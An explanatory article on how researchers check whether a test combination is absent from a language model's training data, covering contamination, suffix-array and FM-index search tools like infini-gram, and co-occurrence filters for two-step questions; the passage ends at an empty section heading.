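# How to check that a test combination is absent from a language model's training data

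## What it means for a combination to be absent from training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and the writing is called the pretraining corpus. The model takes in the corpus as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "cat" is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If every word counts as one token, the phrase "a homemade cat" contains two 2-grams ("a homemade" and "homemade cat") and one 3-gram.

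A person who knows the words and grammar of an unfamiliar sentence can usually work out what it means. Philosophers and linguists explain this by the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional view that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. Researchers use combinations to test language models for a similar ability. A combination is two or more parts that a model should already know, such as words, entities, objects or skills, used together in one test item. The test depends on the combination being new.

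If the pretraining corpus already contains the combination, or something equivalent to it, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can generalise, because it may have memorised the answer. Researchers call this contamination. Jean Berko avoided the same problem in a 1958 study of children by using an invented word. She showed them a creature called a "wug", then two of them, and asked for the plural. No child had heard "wugs" before, so a child who said it had to be applying a rule. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, imagine the same test with a slug. A child who answers "slugs" may have heard the word already, so the answer is no evidence of a rule.

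### How pretraining broke the older tests

Researchers could once easily ensure that a combination was absent from training data, because they wrote both the training set and the test set and the model learned from nothing else. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) gave models English sentences to translate into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1), where x1 is a cat and x2 is a smiling event whose agent is x1. A set of grammar rules generated every sentence, so Kim and Linzen could decide exactly what to leave out of the 24,155 training examples. The word "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), but in the test it is an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). "Cobra" is the subject of "helped" in training, but it is the subject of "froze" only in the test. Training sentences nest clauses and phrases at most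 two deep, while some test sentences nest them three to twelve deep. The test covers 21 such gaps, with 1,000 sentences for each.

Models trained on COGS alone got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of sentences with combinations left out of the training data. The low scores reflect both the models' skill at combining and incidental details of the formulas' notation, which *ReCOGS* (2023) later showed to have a large effect. But the combinations were certainly new to the models, which had no other training data.

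Researchers then began to run pretrained models on the same test. Among them were Google's T5 models, which were pretrained on C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. Emin Orhan fine-tuned a T5 model on the COGS examples and in 2021 reported a score of about 83% on the withheld combinations, a large improvement over earlier results.

Kim and colleagues objected that the control behind this figure no longer existed. COGS keeps the word "hedgehog" out of object position in its training set, but people on the web write about seeing, feeding and photographing hedgehogs, so C4 almost certainly contains sentences with the word as an object. C4 also contains the word far more than once. Kim and colleagues did not count the sentences in C4 that use it as an object. Searching for a word in a particular grammatical role is much harder than searching for the word alone, and a count was hardly necessary for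 such an ordinary noun.

They replaced the 21 withheld words with stand-ins that could not have appeared in T5's pretraining data. In one version, they invented strings of letters such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw" and searched C4 to make sure none occurred there. In the other, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary after pretraining. This guarantees absence without a search, but it alters the model. T5 represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and someone has to choose the starting numbers for each new token. T5 scored lower with the stand-ins in every case, at 64–69% with invented words and 6–32% with new tokens.

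It is harder to say how much of that fall was due to the loss of earlier exposure. Kim and colleagues also tested the stand-ins in new sentences where they kept the grammatical role they had in training. With invented words, T5 got 70–78% of these right, close to the 74–80% it scored when the same words appeared in withheld roles. A good part of the drop therefore seems to come from the strangeness of the words. With new tokens, T5 scored 79% in the trained roles and 37% in the withheld roles in the most favourable variant, so there the missing combination did lower the score further. Yet a small T5 with no pretraining scored 75% with new tokens, while the fully pretrained version scored 28%. Pretraining apparently makes a model worse at learning tokens that are added later, which is a different effect from the loss of earlier exposure to a word such as "hedgehog".

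Kim and colleagues want to know whether a learner who understands "X saw Y" also understands "Y saw X" without ever having met it. A model that has already met "Y saw X" can't be used to test this. One could defend the 83% by arguing that translating sentences into formulas was new to T5 whatever its corpus contained, so controlling the COGS examples is enough. Kim and colleagues answer that this changes the question, which seems right regardless of how large the overestimate was.

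### How much text there is to search

T5 is an old model, and its scores reveal little about current ones. The loss of control that those scores exposed has become worse because corpora have grown. Kim and colleagues' main T5 model was trained on 1 trillion tokens of C4 text. DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and it identifies the contents only by broad categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of words and finds that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind C4, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

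Outsiders can search only what a developer publishes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens that they drew from it for pretraining, and the data for every later stage. A model with this kind of release is called an open-data model. Many other developers release the finished model but not its training data, so researchers who study such a model usually search a public corpus instead, called a proxy corpus. The search is reliable only to the extent that the proxy corpus resembles the actual training data.

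A claim of absence is incomplete if it covers only the web text and leaves out later training stages. After pretraining, Olmo 3's developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on up to 100 billion tokens of long documents, then on worked examples and practice problems. There is much less of this material than web text, but it looks much more like a test. Ettinger and colleagues warn that in models with undisclosed data, it may include the evaluation itself.

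### Four claims of absence

Even when the whole corpus is available, "absent" can mean several things. For example, in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) had people and language models judge whether a homemade cat is still a cat. A test writer who uses this question and wants to say that the combination "homemade cat" was absent from the training data could be making any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

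| Claim | A training text that would refute it | Method that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| This exact string is absent | Any page with the words "homemade cat" in a row | Exact search with a text index |
| These parts never occur together | A post about homemade bread that mentions the baker's cat | Search for co-occurrence |
| No text has the same content in other words | An account of a toy kitten that somebody sewed from old shirts | Approximate matching and matching by meaning |
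| No text exercises the same set of skills together | An argument over whether a toy elephant is an elephant | Rarity arguments, which calculate instead of searching |

The table's order is loose because a claim doesn't always imply the ones above it. If two words never occur together, the string that joins them must also be absent. But the bread post disproves the claim about co-occurrence without disproving the claim about content. Claims further down the table rule out more of the help that the model could get from its training data.

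Exact strings are useful because a search can settle whether they appear in the training data. One common tool is the suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted by the text that follows it, and makes any string quick to find. The author still has to choose which string to look for. The full question "Is a homemade cat still a cat?" may well be missing from a corpus in which "homemade cat" is common, so the absence of a longer string is weaker evidence that the combination is absent. But if no document contains the 2-gram "homemade cat", none contains a longer n-gram that includes it.

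Searching for an exact string can also miss real uses of a combination and return false matches. A search for "homemade cat" misses "home-made cats" but matches recipes for "homemade cat food", where "homemade" describes the food. Ross and colleagues ran into the second problem when they had Llama 3 write stories around their word pairs and it turned a "useful attack" into a "useful attack dog".

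Two parts co-occur when they appear in the same document, or within a set distance of each other. Checking for co-occurrence avoids the problems of spelling variants of the phrase and changes in word order. Words as common as "homemade" and "cat" surely co-occur in any large web corpus, but this hardly matters, because a bread recipe by a cat owner contains nothing about homemade cats. The claim that two parts never co-occur is more useful when the parts are rare. Kim and colleagues took this to the extreme by inventing words. If "bahufowu" occurs nowhere in C4, then no combination that includes it does either. The drawback is that the invented words were unfamiliar to T5, which had to learn each one from a single example.

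Most of the difficulty starts with the claim about content. In one story that Llama 3 wrote for Ross and colleagues, a seamstress helps her son make a cat out of old T-shirts, with polyester stuffing and a felt face. The story includes the phrase "homemade cat" because the instructions required it. Without the word "homemade", a search for the pair would find nothing, but a reader would learn just as much about what a homemade cat is. A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses the same problem as a test item, or gives its solution, in different words. Researchers look for semantic duplicates by comparing embeddings, which can represent whole passages as well as single tokens. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, but researchers have to decide how similar two passages must be to count as duplicates. This kind of search can find a duplicate, but an empty result is weaker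 evidence of absence than an empty result from a string search.

Training data may lack a combination but still exercise the skills needed to answer a question about it. To answer the question about the homemade cat, a model needs to know how "homemade" changes a thing and what makes something a cat, then judge whether a homemade cat is still a cat. Understanding a text about toy elephants takes the same kinds of knowledge and judgement, even if the text never mentions cats. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) examines how well a model could do by relying on such neighbouring cases. For example, a model that has learned that counterfeit watches are watches and counterfeit purses are purses might conclude that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf without working out what the phrase means. Ross and colleagues wrote a program that judged unseen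 pairs only by their similarity to frequent ones. On a scale from 0, perfect agreement with the distribution of human answers, to 1, the greatest possible disagreement, the program scored 0.25 on the unseen pairs and the best language model scored 0.17. They take this as evidence that the language model does more than draw analogies. That is a reasonable interpretation, but their program had only 279 stored pairs to draw on, while the language model had a web-sized corpus containing far closer neighbours.

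Nobody can list all the texts that exercise a given set of skills, so no search can prove that the training data contains none of them. Skill-Mix, which tests a model by asking for a short passage that displays several named skills at once, instead argues that there are so many possible sets of skills that most of them cannot have occurred in any corpus.

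## Exact search: finding any string in trillions of words

A text index lets a computer look up any string, such as "homemade cat", in seconds or less, and it can show that a string is missing as quickly as it can find one. Building the index takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once. Without an index, a program would have to read the whole corpus again for each phrase, which is impractical with trillions of tokens and thousands of test items.

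### A suffix array for seven words

Suppose the whole corpus is the text "a toy cat is not a cat", with one token per word. A suffix starts at each of the seven positions and runs to the end of the text. The suffix at position 1 is the full text, and the suffix at position 6 is "a cat". Building the suffix array means sorting the suffixes alphabetically, word by word. If one suffix is the beginning of another, the shorter one goes first.

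| Row | Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a cat |
| 2 | 1 | a toy cat is not a cat |
| 3 | 7 | cat |
| 4 | 3 | cat is not a cat |
| 5 | 4 | is not a cat |
| 6 | 5 | not a cat |
| 7 | 2 | toy cat is not a cat |

The middle column is the suffix array: 6, 1, 7, 3, 4, 5, 2. The computer stores only these numbers and the original text, because each number shows where in the text to find the words beside it in the right-hand column.

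Every occurrence of a phrase is the beginning of some suffix, so sorting brings all the occurrences together. Binary search finds them by repeatedly checking the middle row and discarding the half of the list that can't contain the phrase. A search for "toy cat" starts at row 4, which begins with "cat". That comes before "toy" in the alphabet, so the search discards rows 1 to 4. Row 6, the middle of the remaining rows, begins with "not", which is also too early. Row 7 begins with "toy cat", and the array gives its position as 2. To count a phrase, the computer finds the first and last rows that begin with it. Rows 3 and 4 begin with "cat", so the word occurs twice.

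A search for "homemade cat" starts at row 4, which begins with "cat" and is too early in the alphabet. Row 6 begins with "not" and row 5 with "is", and both are too late. The phrase would have to be between rows 4 and 5, which are adjacent, so the text doesn't contain it. This search took three comparisons. Doubling the length of the text adds only one more, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40.

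### Infini-gram

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for four public corpora: Dolma (3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion). The total of about 5 trillion tokens evidently counts C4 at least twice, because RedPajama has a C4 portion with 364,868,892 documents, exactly as many as C4 itself.

Infini-gram stores each token of the text in 2 bytes, which is enough for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Each pointer in the suffix array takes another 5 bytes, enough to number about 1.1 trillion places. That makes 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes (TB) for 5 trillion tokens. An older method lists every n-gram in a table with its count. For RedPajama, a table of 5-grams alone would fill 28 TB, and it couldn't be used to look up a 6-gram. RedPajama's suffix array and text together take 10 TB and can be searched for strings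 of any length.

On RedPajama, Liu and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds per count, whether the query had 2 tokens or 1,000. Length hardly matters because the computer spends most of its time fetching data from disk, and comparing a few more words takes almost no extra time. A search also returns the position of every match, so a researcher can open the documents and see how each one uses the phrase. Corpora too large for a computer's memory have to be split into pieces, or shards, but the result is the same because the program searches each shard and adds up the counts.

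Each index works for only one corpus and one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so a new crawl or a new tokenizer requires a new index. Liu and colleagues took about two days to build the RedPajama index on a server with 128 processor cores. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) moves the sorting to a graphics processor and builds indexes 3.0 to 8.2 times faster than infini-gram's software on the same server. It indexed C4 in 23 minutes, and its search program gave the same counts as infini-gram on every set of queries tested. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also speeds up exact lookup.

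Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation now lists a public index for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open-data predecessor of Olmo 3. The index holds 4.61 trillion tokens, about 35 billion more than the index of the OLMo 2 pretraining mix. The extra tokens presumably come from later training stages, where test-like material is most likely to appear.

### A compressed index

Infini-gram's index is larger than the text it covers, which becomes a problem for whole web crawls. The FM-index, a structure common in genetics, is smaller than the text and can replace it. It relies on the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a reversible way of reordering text.

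As an example, we can take the string "banana" and add an end mark, #, that sorts before every letter. We sort the suffixes as before, this time letter by letter, and note the letter that comes just before each suffix in the text. Nothing comes before the full string, so we note the end mark instead.

| Row | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | a |
| 2 | a# | n |
| 3 | ana# | n |
| 4 | anana# | b |
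| 5 | banana# | # |
| 6 | na# | a |
| 7 | nana# | a |

The right-hand column, read downwards, is the transform, annb#aa. The transform tends to put equal letters next to each other. In an English corpus, for instance, many suffixes that begin with "he" have a "t" before them.

Backward search finds a string by starting from its last letter. To find "ana" in "banana", the search begins with the rows that start with "a", which are rows 2 to 4. The next letter to the left is "n". Rows 2 to 4 contain the first and second n's in the right-hand column, which correspond to the first and second rows that start with "n". These are rows 6 and 7, and both begin with "na". The last step adds the other "a". Rows 6 and 7 contain the second and third a's in the right-hand column, which correspond to the second and third rows that start with "a". These are rows 3 and 4, and both begin with "ana", so "ana"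 occurs twice in "banana".

The correspondence holds because both sets of rows are in the same order. Suffixes that start with "n" are sorted by the text after the "n", and so are the n's in the right-hand column.

In general, let C(x) be the number of characters in the text that sort before x, and let count(x, r) be the number of x's in the first r places of the right-hand column. If the current matches fill rows f to l, then adding x in front gives a new range:

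first row = C(x) + count(x, f − 1) + 1

last row = C(x) + count(x, l)

For the step from "a" to "na", the first row is 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 and the last is 5 + 2 = 7. Extending "na" to "nna" gives a first row of 8 and a last row of 7. The range is empty, so "nna" is absent.

*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to web text. The system stores the transformed text in a tree that gives frequent characters short codes and can count any character quickly. It keeps only every 32nd pointer of the suffix array and computes the others when needed. The index is 44% the size of the text and doesn't need a separate copy of it. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB in 50 days on one machine, and the conference version of the paper reports 83 TB in 99 days.

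They report that their compressed index is 7% of the size of a standard suffix array, but that comparison assumes one pointer for every byte of text. Infini-gram stores one pointer per token, and on the Pile the compressed index is about a fifth the size of infini-gram's.

The system is slow with long queries, taking 25 seconds to search for 1,000 characters on the largest corpus that Xu and colleagues indexed. To display a matching document, it has to rebuild the text one character at a time, which takes up to 4.5 seconds for 3,000 characters. Short queries are much faster. At the measured 0.87 seconds for a 20-character string, a test writer could check 5,000 short phrases in a little over an hour.

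### A suffix automaton

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) presents Rusty-DAWG, a search tool that prioritizes speed over saving space. It builds a compact suffix automaton, a network of states and arrows in which every path from the start spells a string that occurs in the corpus. The computer reads a query one token at a time and follows the matching arrow. If there is none, it drops tokens from the front of the current match until it can continue. After each token, it records the length of the longest string ending at that token that occurs in the corpus.

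With the seven-word corpus above, the query "a toy cat is a cat" gives the lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2. The length falls from 4 to 1 at the second "a" because "is a" never appears in the corpus. An n-gram in the query is present in the corpus exactly when the length at its last token is n or more, so one pass checks n-grams of every length. The drop also shows where two sequences found in the corpus meet, which is useful for studying combinations.

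The three tools can be compared on the Pile. The sizes below for infini-gram and Rusty-DAWG are calculated from their bytes per token, which are 7 and 29 respectively.

| Tool | Index | Size for the Pile | Time to look up a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Suffix array | About 2.7 TB | About 14 milliseconds at almost any length |
| Infini-gram mini | FM-index | 0.59 TB | 0.1 seconds for 10 characters, 4.8 seconds for 1,000 |
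| Rusty-DAWG | Suffix automaton | About 9.7 TB | Grows with the query but not with the corpus |

### From matches to a verdict

A test item may be a paragraph long, and if the only copy in the training data differs by one comma, a search for the full text gives a count of zero. Researchers therefore cut the item into short overlapping pieces and search for each one.

Xu and colleagues use windows of 50 characters, with a new window starting at each word. They calculate the share of windows that occur in the corpus:

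share = windows found at least once ÷ all windows in the item

An item is "clean" if the share is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. Xu and colleagues took these cut-offs from Meta's report on its Llama 2 models and changed only the category names.

This rule measures copying, so it can give the wrong answer about whether a combination is in the corpus. For example, a test writer might take a 400-character question from a website and change one word in the middle to create a new combination. If the question is made up of five-letter words and spaces, it has 59 windows. Nine contain the changed word and no longer match, but the other 50 still do. The share is therefore 85%, and the rule labels the item dirty even if nobody has ever written about that combination. A long question in fresh wording can just as easily come out clean, although it depends on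 a pair of words that appears thousands of times in the corpus.

Other developers have chosen different lengths. According to tianpan.co (2026), a blog, OpenAI checked for 13-gram overlap with GPT-3 and 50-character overlap with GPT-4. Thirteen ordinary English words take up about 75 characters, so the 50-character rule catches shorter copied fragments. It also doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. Light rewording defeats both rules. Changing one word in every thirteen leaves no 13-gram intact, and with five-letter words, changing one in every nine leaves no 50-character window intact. Neither rule can be used to check for "Is a homemade cat still a cat?", because it has only seven words and 30 characters.

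The result also depends on whether the share of matching 13-grams is calculated over the test question or the training document. When Liu and colleagues cleaned their corpora, they used a filter that deletes a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the evaluation data. The filter removed 0.08% of documents from RedPajama and 0.6% from the Pile. It works well for removing duplicates of whole documents, which was their aim. But if a 5,000-word web page quotes a 100-word test question in full, only about 2% of the page's 13-grams match, and the page stays. A model retrained on the filtered data could therefore still have seen the question.

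### Results on 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the window rule to 24 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and found more than trivial contamination in 12. The highest rates came from DCLM-baseline, 17 TB of filtered web text from a decade of crawls. In that corpus, 27.7% of the sampled items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, were dirty, as were about a third of those from ARC, a set of school science questions, and 40.1% of those from SQuAD, a reading test. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, two sets of programming problems, had no dirty items there.

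For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question, so the SQuAD figure doesn't show whether the questions were in the training data. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and a model trained on a Wikipedia article has an advantage in answering questions about it, even if it wasn't trained on the questions.

The cut-offs also mean that a researcher who reports only the dirty rate could call a benchmark free of contamination even when many of its items are suspicious. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of its 1,000 sampled items were suspicious.

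To check for false alarms, Xu and colleagues took each dirty item's rarest window, retrieved 400 characters on either side of it and had the language model GPT-4o mini classify the match. In DCLM-baseline, it classified 82.6% of the dirty items as appearing with the correct answer in the same form, 2.1% with the answer in other words, and 10.9% without the correct answer. It classified 1% as false positives, compared with about 3% in both the Pile and the January 2025 crawl. One false positive was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line of unrelated dialogue.

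False positives therefore seem rare, as far as a language model can judge from one excerpt. However, the check covered only items that the search had flagged. Xu and colleagues give no rate for contaminated items that the search missed, and such misses would undermine a claim of absence. The matches without an answer also matter, because they show that the corpus contains the combination even if they don't reveal the solution.

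### What a zero count proves

If the index is complete and the software works, a zero count proves that no document in the index contains that exact sequence of tokens or characters. People make mistakes when they infer more than this from a zero count.

Infini-gram's search matches only whole tokens, according to its documentation, so a query for "a" counts the word but not the letter inside other words. A search for "homemade cat" will therefore miss "homemade cats" if "cats" has its own token. It can also miss the phrase in quotation marks, because many tokenizers give a word one token after a space and a different one after an opening quotation mark. Infini-gram mini matches characters instead, according to its *API Endpoint* documentation, so the same search finds "homemade cats", but it also finds unrelated phrases such as "homemade catnip toys".

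Both tools are case-sensitive. A careful search for our phrase would include four patterns of capitals (as in "Homemade Cat" and "HOMEMADE CAT"), three spellings ("homemade", "home-made" and "home made") and both singular and plural. That makes 24 strings, or 48 if a line break can replace the space before "cat". Searches for longer strings are more likely to miss a copy because of a small difference in the text. If a website uses curly apostrophes and the test item has straight ones, every window that contains an apostrophe fails to match.

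The indexed text may differ from the text the model was trained on, even when both come from the same web crawl. Web pages contain formatting code, so a program has to extract the readable text. Xu and colleagues used Resiliparse for their web crawls. A developer who uses another extractor may keep a table, caption or formula that Resiliparse drops, or break the lines in different places.

The largest errors come from searching the wrong corpus. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table of results, lists successive web crawls separately. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the dirty rate was 0.7% in the April 2025 crawl, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. The table doesn't explain the jump. In the January crawl, Xu and colleagues traced most of the dirty GSM8K items to a single dataset that reprinted the questions with deliberately faulty solutions,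 and one such page could have had the same effect in May. Anyone who searched only the April crawl would have declared the benchmark almost clean, even though a model trained on the May crawl could have been trained on most of its questions.

### Absence is normal for long strings

A zero count for a long string means little, even if you search the right corpus and cover every spelling. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched RedPajama for the n-grams of three question sets. They counted 1.3 trillion tokens and left out the books for copyright reasons. The table shows the percentage of n-grams with no match.

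| Question set | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 14.97 | 31.99 |
| NQ-Open (questions to a search engine) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 4.79 | 21.09 | 44.44 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.56 | 9.40 | 24.80 |

These n-grams are counted in tokens, and "Manifesto" alone takes three, so a 5-gram can span fewer than five words. Almost a third of the 5-grams in ordinary quiz questions are still missing from a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the vocabulary, while the corpus stays the same size.

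Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models must combine familiar parts in new ways much more often than people assume. Their examples make this less convincing. One missing string is "asked king to send him", but a corpus of this size surely includes many passages in which someone asks the king to send them something. The string is new only because it lacks "the". They also had GPT-4o pick out key phrases from the questions and found no match for 41% of those from TriviaQA and 55% of those from NQ-Open. One missing NQ-Open phrase was "macos operating system", probably because Apple writes "macOS" with capital letters, even though Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for variants. These zero counts are correct, but they don't show that anything in the questions would be unfamiliar to a model.

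The 2-gram figures are more useful to a test writer. Very few of the word pairs that people write are missing from a large corpus, so the absence of a pair of common words is informative. The share of missing pairs depends on the kind of text. Merrill and colleagues found that 5% of the 2-grams in Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date were missing from the Pile, over 150 times the rate for TriviaQA in RedPajama. RedPajama is about four times as large as the Pile, which can explain only part of the gap. Unusual names, symbols and typing errors probably account for much of the rest. Among 10-grams, 98% were missing, so almost any ten-token stretch of new human writing would pass a test for exact novelty.

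Merrill and colleagues collected these figures as a baseline for text written by Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. In text from the largest Pythia model, 8% of 2-grams were new, slightly more than in the human writing. Only 93% of 10-grams were new, a lower share than in the human writing, because the model repeated more long passages, many of them software licences and standard code. Larger Pythia models copied more than smaller ones. Pythia dates from 2023 and its largest version is small by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

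Their check of the Pile's validation set has held up better. The Pile's creators had set these documents aside for testing, so none of them should have been in the training portion. Yet 2.4% of the 1,000-token samples that Merrill and colleagues took from the set appeared there word for word, and 25% shared a run of at least 50 tokens with it. They estimate that matches longer than about 23 tokens should almost never occur by chance in a corpus of that size. Text on the web is often duplicated, so other copies of a document can remain in the training portion after one copy is set aside.

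## Searching for parts that occur together

Ross and colleagues found no match for "counterfeit scarf" in C4, but C4 may still contain text about counterfeit scarves. A search for the 2-gram would miss "the scarf turned out to be counterfeit", which reverses the order of the parts, and "a counterfeit silk scarf", which puts a word between them. It would also miss "a fake pashmina", which uses different words for both parts.

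The parts of a fact can be much further apart. A biography may name its subject in the first paragraph and a former employer in the fortieth, and a phrase search would not connect them. A co-occurrence search finds where each part appears separately, then checks whether any of those places are close together.

### From lists of names to a verdict

Take the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson was born in 1984 and the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. A model is supposed to combine two facts to get there. But a great many pages mention Johansson and the United States together, and a model that merely associates her with the country would also be right. A test writer can check for this as follows:

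1. Choose the parts that must not co-occur. Here they are Johansson and the United States. The search should ignore 1984, because the model can learn the two separate facts only from texts that mention Johansson with 1984 and 1984 with the Games.
2. List the names of each part, such as "Scarlett Johansson" and "ScarJo" for one and "United States", "USA" and "America" for the other.
3. Choose a window. It may be adjacent words, a sentence, a fixed number of tokens or a whole document.
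4. Look up every name and merge the results into one list of positions for each part.
5. Compare the two lists, and discard the question if a position on one is within the window of a position on the other.

Suppose Johansson's names occur at token 120 of document 8 and token 40 of document 15, while names for the United States occur at token 505 of document 8 and token 9 of document 21. Only document 8 is on both lists, and its two mentions are 385 tokens apart. If the window is the whole document, this is a hit and the test writer discards the question, but with a 100-token window the question stays. The comparison is quick because both lists are sorted, so the computer can move down them together without checking every pair.

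It makes sense to include doubtful names in the list. A false match, such as "South America" for "America", only makes the test writer discard a good question, which is less serious than keeping a bad one because a name was missing. Even a list that includes doubtful names won't cover pronouns, misspellings, descriptions such as "the actress who plays Black Widow", or pages in languages that the test writer forgot.

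### When a zero is only an estimate

Infini-gram, the suffix-array tool from the previous section, can compare the lists itself. A query such as "natural language processing AND deep learning" counts the places where both phrases occur near each other. OR joins alternative names, and infini-gram applies it before AND, the reverse of the usual order in programming. The query "A OR B AND C OR D" therefore counts the places where either name for the first part (A or B) occurs near either name for the second (C or D).

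By default, the two phrases can be at most 100 tokens apart, and the public service allows no more than 1,000. The documentation for Infini-gram's *Python Package*, which runs the same searches on the user's own machine, gives an example from the Pile's validation set. The query about language processing and deep learning has 6 hits there within 100 tokens and 14 within 1,000. Documents in infini-gram's original corpora average about 860 tokens, so a distance of 1,000 covers a typical web page, but a few documents run to 20 million tokens.

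Frequent words cause a more serious problem. The count for a single phrase is always exact, but in an AND query, if a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the total from a random sample. For "this AND that" in the Pile's validation set, the estimate was 982,128 and the exact count was 480,107. Overestimates don't undermine a claim of absence, but sampling can also produce a zero for two words that do co-occur. Infini-gram's documentation gives the example of "birds AND oil", words that must occur together in any large web corpus because it would contain reports of oil spills that mention birds.

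For example, suppose that "birds" and "oil" each occur 5 million times and are close together in 1,000 places. If the program independently samples 50,000 occurrences of each word, or 1%, each co-occurrence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both samples. The expected number of hits is 0.1, so about 90% of such searches would return zero.

Each result comes with a field called "approx", which is true if the program used sampling. A zero proves absence within the window only if this field is false. The public service lets users raise the sampling threshold to 500,000 matches. A local copy has no fixed limit, and the count becomes exact once the threshold is at least as high as the number of matches for the most frequent phrase. The Pile's index costs roughly $240 to download at the rate quoted in the documentation. If one part is rare, a cheaper method is to retrieve every document that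 contains it and search those documents for the other part, which gives an exact answer for whole documents of any length.

### The cost of a wide window

Absence from every document is more convincing than absence from every sentence, but far fewer pairs meet the stricter condition. If two words were scattered at random through a corpus, the expected number of co-occurrences would be:

expected number = occurrences of A × occurrences of B × positions in the window ÷ tokens in the corpus

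Suppose words A and B each occur a million times in a trillion tokens. If B has to come directly after A, the expected number of co-occurrences is 1. It rises to 200 if B can be within 100 tokens on either side of A, and to about 860 if B can be anywhere in a document of average length. When the expected number is m, the chance of finding no co-occurrence is about e^−m, which is 37% for adjacent words and practically zero for the two wider windows. For two equally common words to have a 37% chance of never sharing a document, each could occur only about 34,000 times.

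Most pages have a topic, so words from the same topic appear together more often than the formula predicts, and words from unrelated topics appear together less often. This makes the surviving pairs even odder. If two familiar words never share a document, it is probably because nobody has had reason to mention them together. A model that is good at combining things may still fail on such a pair because the question is strange.

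### Two-step questions

SOCRATES, a set of two-step questions from 2024, uses a document-wide window. Its developers wanted to know whether models can combine two facts "latently", meaning without writing out the intermediate step. Most of the models they tested had undisclosed training data, so they searched a proxy corpus of 4.8 billion documents. They kept a question only if its first entity and its answer never appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 of about 100,000 candidate questions.

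This is a demanding filter, but the proxy corpus is still smaller than the corpora used to train current models. At 860 tokens per document, it would come to about 4 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of what DeepSeek used for its V4 models. The developers also checked with Google Search, which covers pages that a fixed crawl lacks. However, Google doesn't show every indexed page, its index changes from week to week, and it can't search books or purchased data that a model may have been trained on. It also finds pages written after a model was trained, but these can only lead to the removal of questions that were safe to keep.

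When the best models had learned the two separate facts, they answered about 80% of the questions whose intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 or 6% of those whose intermediate answer was a year. Every question had passed the same filter, so the difference is hard to attribute to co-occurrence alone. One possible explanation is that text about a person or institution repeatedly mentions its country but may give a year only once. The training data would then contain many more examples of the first step of the country questions.

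These scores are now out of date. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from a new dataset, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for SOCRATES. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, element 86.

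That question would probably fail the SOCRATES filter, which searches whole documents, since some history of physics or list of science topics surely mentions both Nikola Tesla and radon. The question is still almost certainly new, because it is hard to imagine a page that links radon to Tesla's age, and a 100-token window might keep it. SOCRATES uses the document-wide window despite such losses because a model could learn to associate two names without any text that explains the connection.

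Even a whole document may be the wrong unit to search. Developers often pack several short documents into one training sequence, so two names from unrelated documents can appear in the same sequence. They also split long documents, so names at opposite ends of a book may never appear in the same sequence. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) examines whether packing affects a model's ability to answer questions of this kind. If it does, a search by document misses some relevant co-occurrences, and finding them requires a record of the order in which the model was given its training data.

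### Invented facts

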